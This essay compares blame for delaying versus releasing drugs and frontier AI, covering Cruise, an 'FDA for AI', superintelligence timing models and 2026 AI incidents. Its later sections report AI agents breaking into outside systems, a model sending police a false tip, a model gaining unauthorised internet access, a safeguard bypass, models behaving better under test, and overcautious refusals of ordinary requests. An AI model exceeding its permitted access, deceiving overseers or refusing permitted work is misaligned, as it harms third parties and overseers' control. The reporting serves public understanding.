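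These demands need not come from omission bias. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three experiments with 4,566 people and attribute the demands to two other tendencies. People distrust decisions made by algorithms, and most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that beats the average driver may seem worse to them than driving themselves. Pedestrians have a different reason to be demanding, because they share the risk without having chosen to ride in the car. Both studies asked what people would accept, not whom they would blame after a crash.

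### What happened to Cruise?

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The driver fled. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise at first did not show it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise denied this, although a law firm it hired later criticised its leaders for how they dealt with regulators.

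Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff. Federal authorities later fined Cruise a total of $2 million over its reports of the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

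The suspension did not cause all of these losses. General Motors also cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. Much of the anger concerned what Cruise had told regulators, and the company might have got its permits back sooner if it had been open about the crash. Even so, the consequences were far greater than any official has faced for keeping such cars off the roads.

It is unclear whether California prevented harm by suspending Cruise or made a delay error. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate, so Cruise's cars may have been safer or more dangerous than the human drivers who replaced them. California's officials could defend the suspension by pointing to the woman under the car, while anyone who thought the suspension would lead to more deaths had no comparable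 case to cite.

### Has anyone paid for keeping the cars out?

Some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to let Waymo operate. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), their officials worry about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. These concerns are legitimate, but keeping the cars out may also lead to more injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars avoid about one serious crash for every five million miles they drive. A city that kept out a fleet driving 20 million miles a year would then have about four more serious crashes a year.

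No official is known to have lost a job or faced a formal inquiry over crashes like these. One reason may be that strong evidence is recent and comes from one company. Another is that a road crash usually has an obvious culprit. If a drunk driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist's family will blame the driver and is unlikely to ask whether, without the delay, a driverless taxi would have been on that street instead.

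Delay seems most likely to draw blame when people can see that something terrible has happened, they know what would have helped, and it was somebody's job to provide it. All three conditions held after Katrina. The whole country watched a single terrible event, everyone knew that stranded people needed boats, food and buses, and FEMA existed to respond to disasters. The conditions are weak or missing for driverless cars. Road deaths are scattered and familiar, the evidence for the cars' benefits still rests on disputed comparisons, and no city official has a clear duty to bring in driverless taxis. Patient groups create some of these conditions by naming both a drug and the agency that is holding it back.

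These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they need testing. They also don't predict which official will lose their job, since Brown resigned and the more powerful Chertoff stayed. A clearer test would be if a city banned driverless taxis after years of good results in neighbouring cities, and a drunk taxi driver then killed several passengers. If reporters asked the mayor about the ban, people would have begun to treat it as a decision that somebody has to answer for.

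## How far does the comparison with drug approval hold for frontier AI?

If the government did nothing for a year, no new drug would get the FDA approval it needs to reach the American market, but companies would go on releasing AI models. The *default*, which is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing, is therefore the opposite in the two fields.

Omission bias should therefore favour release, because it leads people to blame an official more for stopping a useful model than for failing to stop a dangerous one. The officials in the Carozile experiment also protected the status quo. That meant keeping a new drug out, but for AI it would mean letting companies continue to release models.

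With frontier AI, the victims of a harmful release are still easier to identify than the victims of a delay. If criminals use a released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients know that somebody harmed them. If an official holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, nobody can say which patients it would have saved. This harm is even harder to show than the harm from delaying a drug, because the model would first have had to help someone discover a treatment.

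But release errors may also be harder to see with AI than with drugs. The hospital may never learn which model the criminals used, or whether they would have succeeded without it. Stopping a model, on the other hand, always harms its developer, who can complain, and if the model is already on sale, its customers can complain too. Suppose an official expects blame of 0.2 for failing to stop a bad model and 0.4 for stopping a good one. In the simple model of blame from earlier, her threshold for release is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, so she would release a model with only a 40 percent chance of doing more good than harm. These invented numbers illustrate how fear of blame can make an official too lax as well as too cautious.

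The company's executives, by contrast, choose to release a model and announce it publicly, so people can blame them for an action. Inside the company, however, they may have to justify holding back a finished model more than releasing it, because investors and customers expect a new one. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in favour of licensing, cites reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A company with such commitments has a strong reason not to pause, whatever the public thinks of actions and omissions.

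### The White House considers an FDA for AI

In May 2026 the White House briefly considered reversing the default by requiring AI models to be proven safe before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that it was studying an executive order on future AI models. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) quotes him as wanting them "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the order was meant to protect business and government networks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

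Taken literally, this was a proposal for premarket approval, but Hassett did not describe such a system in detail. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House soon resisted the idea.

President Trump was due to sign an AI order on May 21. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and that its opponents included David Sacks, a venture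 capitalist who has advised Trump on AI.

Trump signed a weaker version on June 2, with a 30-day review. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to set up the following arrangement:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
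3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

Developers do not have to take part. In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing. Sacks slightly overstates this, because section 3(c) only limits what officials can do under that part of the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

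The arrangement gives officials less power than the FDA had in 1938, when an objection from the agency was enough to keep a drug off the market. If an official finds a serious danger in an AI model during the 30 days, the order gives them no power to stop its release. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for review.

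Even so, a voluntary review could change who gets blamed. If criminals later used the model in an attack, reporters could ask what officials had learned during those 30 days and whom they had warned. Officials would then risk blame for a release they had no authority to prevent. They could avoid that risk by learning as little as possible about the model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to premarket control for high-risk uses of AI because it requires an assessment against set standards before deployment.

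### Has the American default changed since June?

Several proposals would let the US government stop dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October.

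Anthropic's draft bill would leave most of the burden of proof on the government. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only the Commerce Department could ask for the order, and that the bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Frances Kelsey, by contrast, could hold back thalidomide without going to court or proving that it would hurt anyone.

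On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but imposes no duties on companies. After a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

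Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, so the default could still change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let officials halt a model but would not require every model to wait for approval, so an official who did nothing would still be allowing the release. The government can also use some older powers against a model, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

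### Would an FDA for AI repeat the drug lag?

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than Hassett's interview. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites testimony to Congress by the retired professor and prominent AI industry critic Gary Marcus, who wanted an agency to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Libertarian writers and organisations quickly opposed the idea.

People who blame the FDA for thousands of deaths have an obvious reason to oppose a similar agency for AI. If reviewers held back heart drugs because they feared blame, AI regulators might hold back useful models for the same reason. The harm could also be wider, since a delayed heart drug affects only heart patients, while a delayed general-purpose model holds up work in medicine, software and science at once.

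The estimates of deaths from drug lag are too uncertain to support a forecast for AI, and the harm from delay may differ in size between the two fields. A patient waiting for the first effective drug against a disease has no good substitute, whereas someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one. For that person, a month's delay means only a month without the new model's improvements, which could be a small loss. But if developers use each model to help build the next, delaying one model could also postpone all its successors.

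It is also unclear how long approval would take. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Drug trials are slow because researchers have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. Researchers can run many tests of an AI model much faster. But if researchers don't agree on what a model must do to pass, officials can keep asking for more tests.

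Some opponents of licensing would rely on self-regulation, lawsuits or a legal duty of care instead. Carpenter and Ezell reply that these tools exist alongside approval in many industries, so having them does not settle whether approval is also useful.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI and where it fails

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who explains the FDA's caution by its concern for its reputation, wrote the paper with Carson Ezell. They ask which features make the FDA's system workable and whether frontier AI shares them. They take no position on whether that system is the best one for drugs.

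*Approval regulation* here means a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies test more carefully because they need approval, and the regulator decides better because it sees the test results. A drug company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because its future profits depend on approval of its next drug. The same should be true of AI companies and their regulator, because they release new models often.

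Frontier AI has some of the features that make approval workable. Only a few large, well-known companies build the most advanced models, and a regulator could supervise them more easily than thousands of small ones, although cheaper training methods could increase their number. Training such a model also takes so much computing power that a data centre operator could notice it even if the developer told nobody.

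Another difference is that a drug stays the same after approval, whereas people can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either may make it more dangerous. A regulator that required new approval for each change would delay many harmless improvements, but one that required approval only for new models could miss a dangerous change to an old one. The company that changes a model may also not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

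Carpenter and Ezell think measuring the risk is a bigger problem. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability from trials with hundreds or thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and there may be possible catastrophes that nobody has thought of.

Testers can look for dangers by *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use to check whether financial institutions could survive a crisis. Stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one. An advanced AI model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, which is not a problem with a drug.

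A regulator also has to check that companies do the tests, which is hard even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research after approval. For banks, they note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners as of 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. Frontier AI developers faced no similar oversight when Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

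Approval would also have to come earlier. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it, for example if somebody steals it. In 2026 companies also disclosed incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had escaped their developers' control. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover these dangers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, or even before a company operates a large data centre. That would lengthen the delay and make the benefits lost to it harder to estimate, because nobody can know how useful a model would be before it exists.

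Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not think the obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took more than half a century to develop after the federal drug law of 1906, while statistics and clinical trials improved. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure in AI by starting with lighter rules, and the classified tests in the June 2026 order may help them learn this for cyberattacks. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that a disaster could happen before regulators have learned enough.

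The lack of good measurements would also leave officials who approve AI models more exposed to blame than drug reviewers. If an approved drug causes harm, an FDA reviewer can point to successful trials that met an established standard. An official who approved an AI model would have much less evidence to cite, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly could easily look careless. It would be safer for the official to ask for one more test. Critics therefore have good reason to think that mandatory approval could be even slower for AI than it was for drugs, unless officials had clear standards and firm deadlines. But the lack of measurements also makes it harder to show that a model is safe enough to release without approval.

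### How much could waiting cost?

Some writers think the stakes of AI are far larger than those of any drug, because *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, might cure most diseases or kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, 2026). His reason is that people alive today will die of old age or disease unless someone prevents it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

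His simplest model compares life expectancies. Suppose a person has 40 years left without superintelligence, but would live another 1,400 years if it arrived and went well. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, the person can expect to live longer with it whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent. Two assumptions do most of the work. One is that superintelligence would nearly stop people from dying of age and disease. The other is that only people who already exist matter, so the loss of all future generations counts for nothing.

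Bostrom then asks when to launch it, since safety research could make waiting worthwhile. A rough calculation, which is not his, shows the trade-off. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year. Suppose launching now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, which leaves people alive today an 80 percent chance of surviving the launch. If a year of safety research cuts the risk to 19 percent, their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.9925 × 0.81, or 80.4 percent, so waiting is better for them. If the research cuts the risk only to 19.5 percent, that chance is 79.9 percent, so launching at once is better.

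This helps explain why Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is the best plan for many of the values he tries. A pause at that point lets researchers study the actual system, so the risk may fall quickly at first. Once progress slows, each further month of waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents. People also disagree about how long to wait because their own risks differ from the average. Someone who is 85 or has terminal cancer is much more likely than average to die during the wait, and so has the same reason to want speed as the AIDS patients of 1988.

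If only the expected number of years matters, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. The reasoning behind the model's 97 percent limit would therefore also justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent very long lives, which almost everyone would call monstrous. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient decides for herself, while a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone.

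In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also says that he has left out the perspective of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, which one would need to decide on the best timing all things considered. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

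The economist Charles Jones reaches less one-sided results in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, people choose how many years to run advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that everyone dies. When they switch it off, they keep the wealth gained and face no further risk.

The best time to stop depends on how much extra wealth improves life. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Under one assumption, well-being is 6 + ln *c* (ln is the natural logarithm), so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Under another, it is 7 − 1/*c*, so however rich people become, well-being never rises above 7. Both formulas give 6 today. Multiplying well-being by the chance of survival gives these results:

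| Years of running AI | Consumption | Chance that everyone dies | Expected value if well-being is 6 + ln *c* | Expected value if well-being is 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | today's level | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 40 | 55 times | 33% | 6.70 | 4.68 |

On the first assumption, people should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. On the second, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4 percent. No safety test of an AI model can show which assumption is right, because the two differ only in how much value they place on being rich.

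Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because extra wealth is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. That brings his results closer to Bostrom's. Much of the disagreement about the harm a pause would do therefore depends on whether advanced AI would mainly make people richer or mainly keep them alive.

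Neither model can settle whether a company should release its next product this month or next month. Most new AI systems are modest improvements on earlier ones, and a few weeks of delay might not change when superintelligence arrives. The two models are relevant to a release only if that release noticeably affects the chance of a catastrophe or the date of a cure.

### Can people undo a bad release?

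Trying something uncertain can be worthwhile because people learn from it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a patient who needs treatment in two periods. A period of good health is worth 1 and a period of illness 0. The known treatment works half the time. The new treatment's success rate is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 50 percent.

If the patient uses the known treatment twice, she can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 healthy periods. If she starts with the new one, what happens depends on the result:

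1. Half the time it works. This is evidence that the treatment is good, so its estimated chance of working again rises to two thirds. She stays with it and can expect 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 healthy periods.
2. Half the time it fails. Its estimated chance of working next time falls to one third, so she switches to the known treatment and can expect 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The average is about 1.08, so she should try the new treatment even though it looked no better at the start. Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that regulators should be more willing to allow uncertain drugs, because doctors can stop using those that fail. The gain is larger with more periods or more patients who can benefit from what doctors learn. It nearly disappears when people already know a lot about the new treatment, since one more result hardly changes their estimate.

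All of the gain comes from being able to switch treatments after a failure. In a variation that is not from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the patient has to stay with the new treatment even if it fails. Her second period is then worth only 0.33 after a failure, and her average is 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 1.00, the same as with the known treatment. If a failure kills her, she gets nothing in the second period, and the average falls to 0.83.

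| What happens after a failure | Start with the new option | Stay with the known option |
|---|---|---|
| People can drop the new option | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| People have to keep the new option | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failure of the new option ends everything | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Failure of either option ends everything | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why Bostrom and his critics disagree. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a similar example in which death ends the treatment whichever option the patient chooses, and the uncertain option is the better choice there too. Bostrom's comparison with surgery treats individual lives this way, because each person will die without superintelligence. People who care most about the survival of humanity will prefer the row above, since individual deaths do not end humanity but a disaster with superintelligence might.

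Where an ordinary release falls in the table depends on how easily the company can withdraw the model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can usually switch it off, as in the first row. If the company has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep and use their copies. That release is much closer to the second row, although people may still find ways to defend themselves against the model. A model that escapes human control and causes an extinction would belong in the third row.

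A release can be worth trying even if it is not perfectly reversible. In this example, the new option is still better if fewer than one in three failures would be final. That figure assumes even odds and that a final failure does no harm beyond the second period. If a model could also kill people who never chose to use it, the acceptable share of final failures would be lower.

In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans applies similar reasoning to proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. Waiting makes sense if researchers can learn about the harms without anyone using AI. But if regulators learn mainly by watching what happens when people use it, they learn little by waiting. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover the harms sooner and can respond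 to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it later.

Both kinds of learning are possible with frontier AI. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws before it is released, but they may not learn how people will misuse it until millions have it. A developer can get some of the benefit of both by starting with a small group of users and keeping the model on its own servers. The trusted partners in the June 2026 order could be that first group. But they will not misuse the model as criminals would, so a month without incidents among them is only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

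## Who has been blamed so far for releasing AI models and for holding them back?

In 2026 the American government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its newest ones. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, twice paused its own training. AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' computers. The table lists the main decisions and what had followed from each by early December.

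| Decision | Who made it | Visible victims | Who complained | Formal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: refuse the Pentagon a Claude model without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Nobody identifiable | The Pentagon | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" |
| June 12 to July 1: withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government, by an order to Anthropic | Customers already using the models | Anthropic, customers, policy writers | None known for officials, who lifted the order on June 30 |
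| Before July: limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | Nobody identifiable | Policy writers | None known |
| August and September: pause training | OpenAI | Nobody identifiable | No prominent complaint known | None known |
| September: shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Nobody identifiable | No prominent complaint known | None known |
| June: run an agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | The Australian government | The prime minister, a parliamentary committee, AI experts | No prosecution, but a new regulator and penalties planned |
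| July: run a test in which agents broke into the company Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | A US senator, the head of the Federal Trade Commission | Senate inquiry, federal subpoena |
| April to October: run Claude models that broke into outside systems or tried to | Anthropic | At least three organisations | The head of the Federal Trade Commission, about such tests in general | Federal subpoena |

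Anthropic received perhaps the harshest formal penalty in the table for holding something back. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Pentagon wanted a version of Claude without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic declined, the Pentagon gave the company a label that barred the department and its partners from using its products. But the Pentagon was a powerful customer that knew what it wanted, unlike a patient who has never heard of a delayed drug.

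### Why the loss of Fable 5 caused an outcry within hours

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on Tuesday, June 9. Only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners had access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a government order to stop any foreign national from using either model, even inside the United States. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

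The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), apologising to customers and arguing that a narrow weakness is no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Tom's Guide described a tech world "scrambling" in *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, but they knew which product they had lost and which government had taken it away.

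Some customers had built Fable 5 into their work. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, writes that businesses in Europe and Asia lost access for 19 days and had no recourse, and quotes one company founder's advice to write a second model into every contract. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so for those 19 days most customers lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model.

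It is unclear whether the withdrawal was a delay error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could do the most worrying thing Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If so, the order protected almost nobody. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also used the 19 days to train a new safeguard, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

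Fear of blame normally gives officials a reason to leave a product on the market once people are using it. But these officials stopped one, possibly because Amazon's report changed what they could expect to be blamed for. The official in the earlier AI example expected blame of 0.2 for failing to stop a bad model and 0.4 for stopping a good one, so she leaned towards release. After a specific warning, reporters could later ask why she ignored it, so the first figure might rise to 0.8. She would then allow a model only if the chance that it was good exceeded 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent, so she would stop one with a 60 percent chance. If protests raised the blame for stopping a good model to 0.8 as well, her threshold would fall to 50 percent and she would let the same model return.

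These numbers are invented, and the officials may have had other motives. McCann traces the order partly to the earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article, Londoño (2026) suspects that the administration uses such powers to retaliate against companies. If he is right, the case is weak evidence of how officials weigh safety against delay.

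The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No official is known to have lost a job over the withdrawal, whereas Vinay Prasad left the FDA eleven days after his agency asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Anthropic made most of the concessions, promising the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

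Customers then complained about the new safeguards. Anthropic knowingly blocks some probably harmless requests to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. When the new safeguard blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon found the model refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary coding. Each wrongly blocked request is a small delay error that the affected user notices at once, while nobody can see the attacks that the safeguard prevents. Excessive caution is therefore the more visible mistake in this kind of decision, whereas critics of drug approval say it is the less visible one there.

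### Would a model nobody had used have found defenders?

If the government had blocked Fable 5 before June 9, Anthropic would probably have complained just as loudly. A developer knows what it has built and how much money it expects to make, so a blocked model always has at least one informed defender. Customers would have had much less to say, since they would have had no interrupted work to point to.

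In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Ordinary customers got nothing comparable until Fable 5 two months later. Some of them would surely have found such a model useful in the meantime, but nobody could list who they were or what they would have done with it.

The delay of GPT-5.6 falls between the two cases, because customers knew about the model but most could not yet use it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI released it more widely in July. Londoño objected to both this delay and the withdrawal of Fable 5, arguing that nobody knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He thinks an agency like the FDA would be better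 in one respect, because it would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. But his complaint about GPT-5.6 is about procedure, and he names nobody harmed by the delay.

OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Even the developer had no reason to complain, since it made the decision itself. Customers lost nothing they already had and could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

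The reaction to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been quieter than the reaction to the withdrawal of Fable 5 because Astra had no customers yet, or because OpenAI chose to shelve it while the government imposed the withdrawal of Fable 5. A government order that blocked an unreleased model against its developer's wishes would better test whether people defend only models they have used. If only the developer and its investors protested, the lack of customers would explain much of the difference.

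Pauses in training are even harder for outsiders to notice, because they take no existing product away from anyone. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company paused again in September after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Training restarted on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

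The September pause left some evidence of its value, which is unusual for prevention. OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, and they found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, as well as a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI could defend the pause by pointing to specific dangers it had removed. However, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, said they had not checked the company's repairs to weaknesses the two organisations had found earlier in the year.

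### Who answered for the breaches?

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, which Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

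On September 30, one day after technology leaders signed the White House's voluntary accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was already investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also wants senior executives to testify under oath.

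In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Eight states sued OpenAI the day before the FTC subpoenas, but a headline in The News International connects their lawsuit to young people's safety and mental health, so it is not evidence of blame for the breaches.

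The Australian case began earlier but took longer to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into three government websites. It reached private files as well as public information, and the private files contained general data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September through a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

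Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the incident "completely unacceptable" but also saying its direct effects were minor. The anger seems to have been partly about the late warning and what a similar agent might do elsewhere. OpenAI admitted to a parliamentary inquiry in October that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Cruise had likewise drawn much of its blame for what it told regulators after its crash.

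Parliament had set up that inquiry in August, before the government knew about the breach. The committee later cited the case in an October letter to Albanese, in which it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents.

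On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review. It plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and it will consider making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, which do not themselves change the law, as the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

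None of this punishes OpenAI for what happened in June. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics says the company is not expected to face any consequences. Congress responded similarly after Vioxx, giving the FDA new powers without publicly punishing anyone for approving the drug.

Australian officials also faced questions about how they had handled the warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. But no official had approved the agent, so nobody in government was in the position of an FDA reviewer who had approved a drug that injured people.

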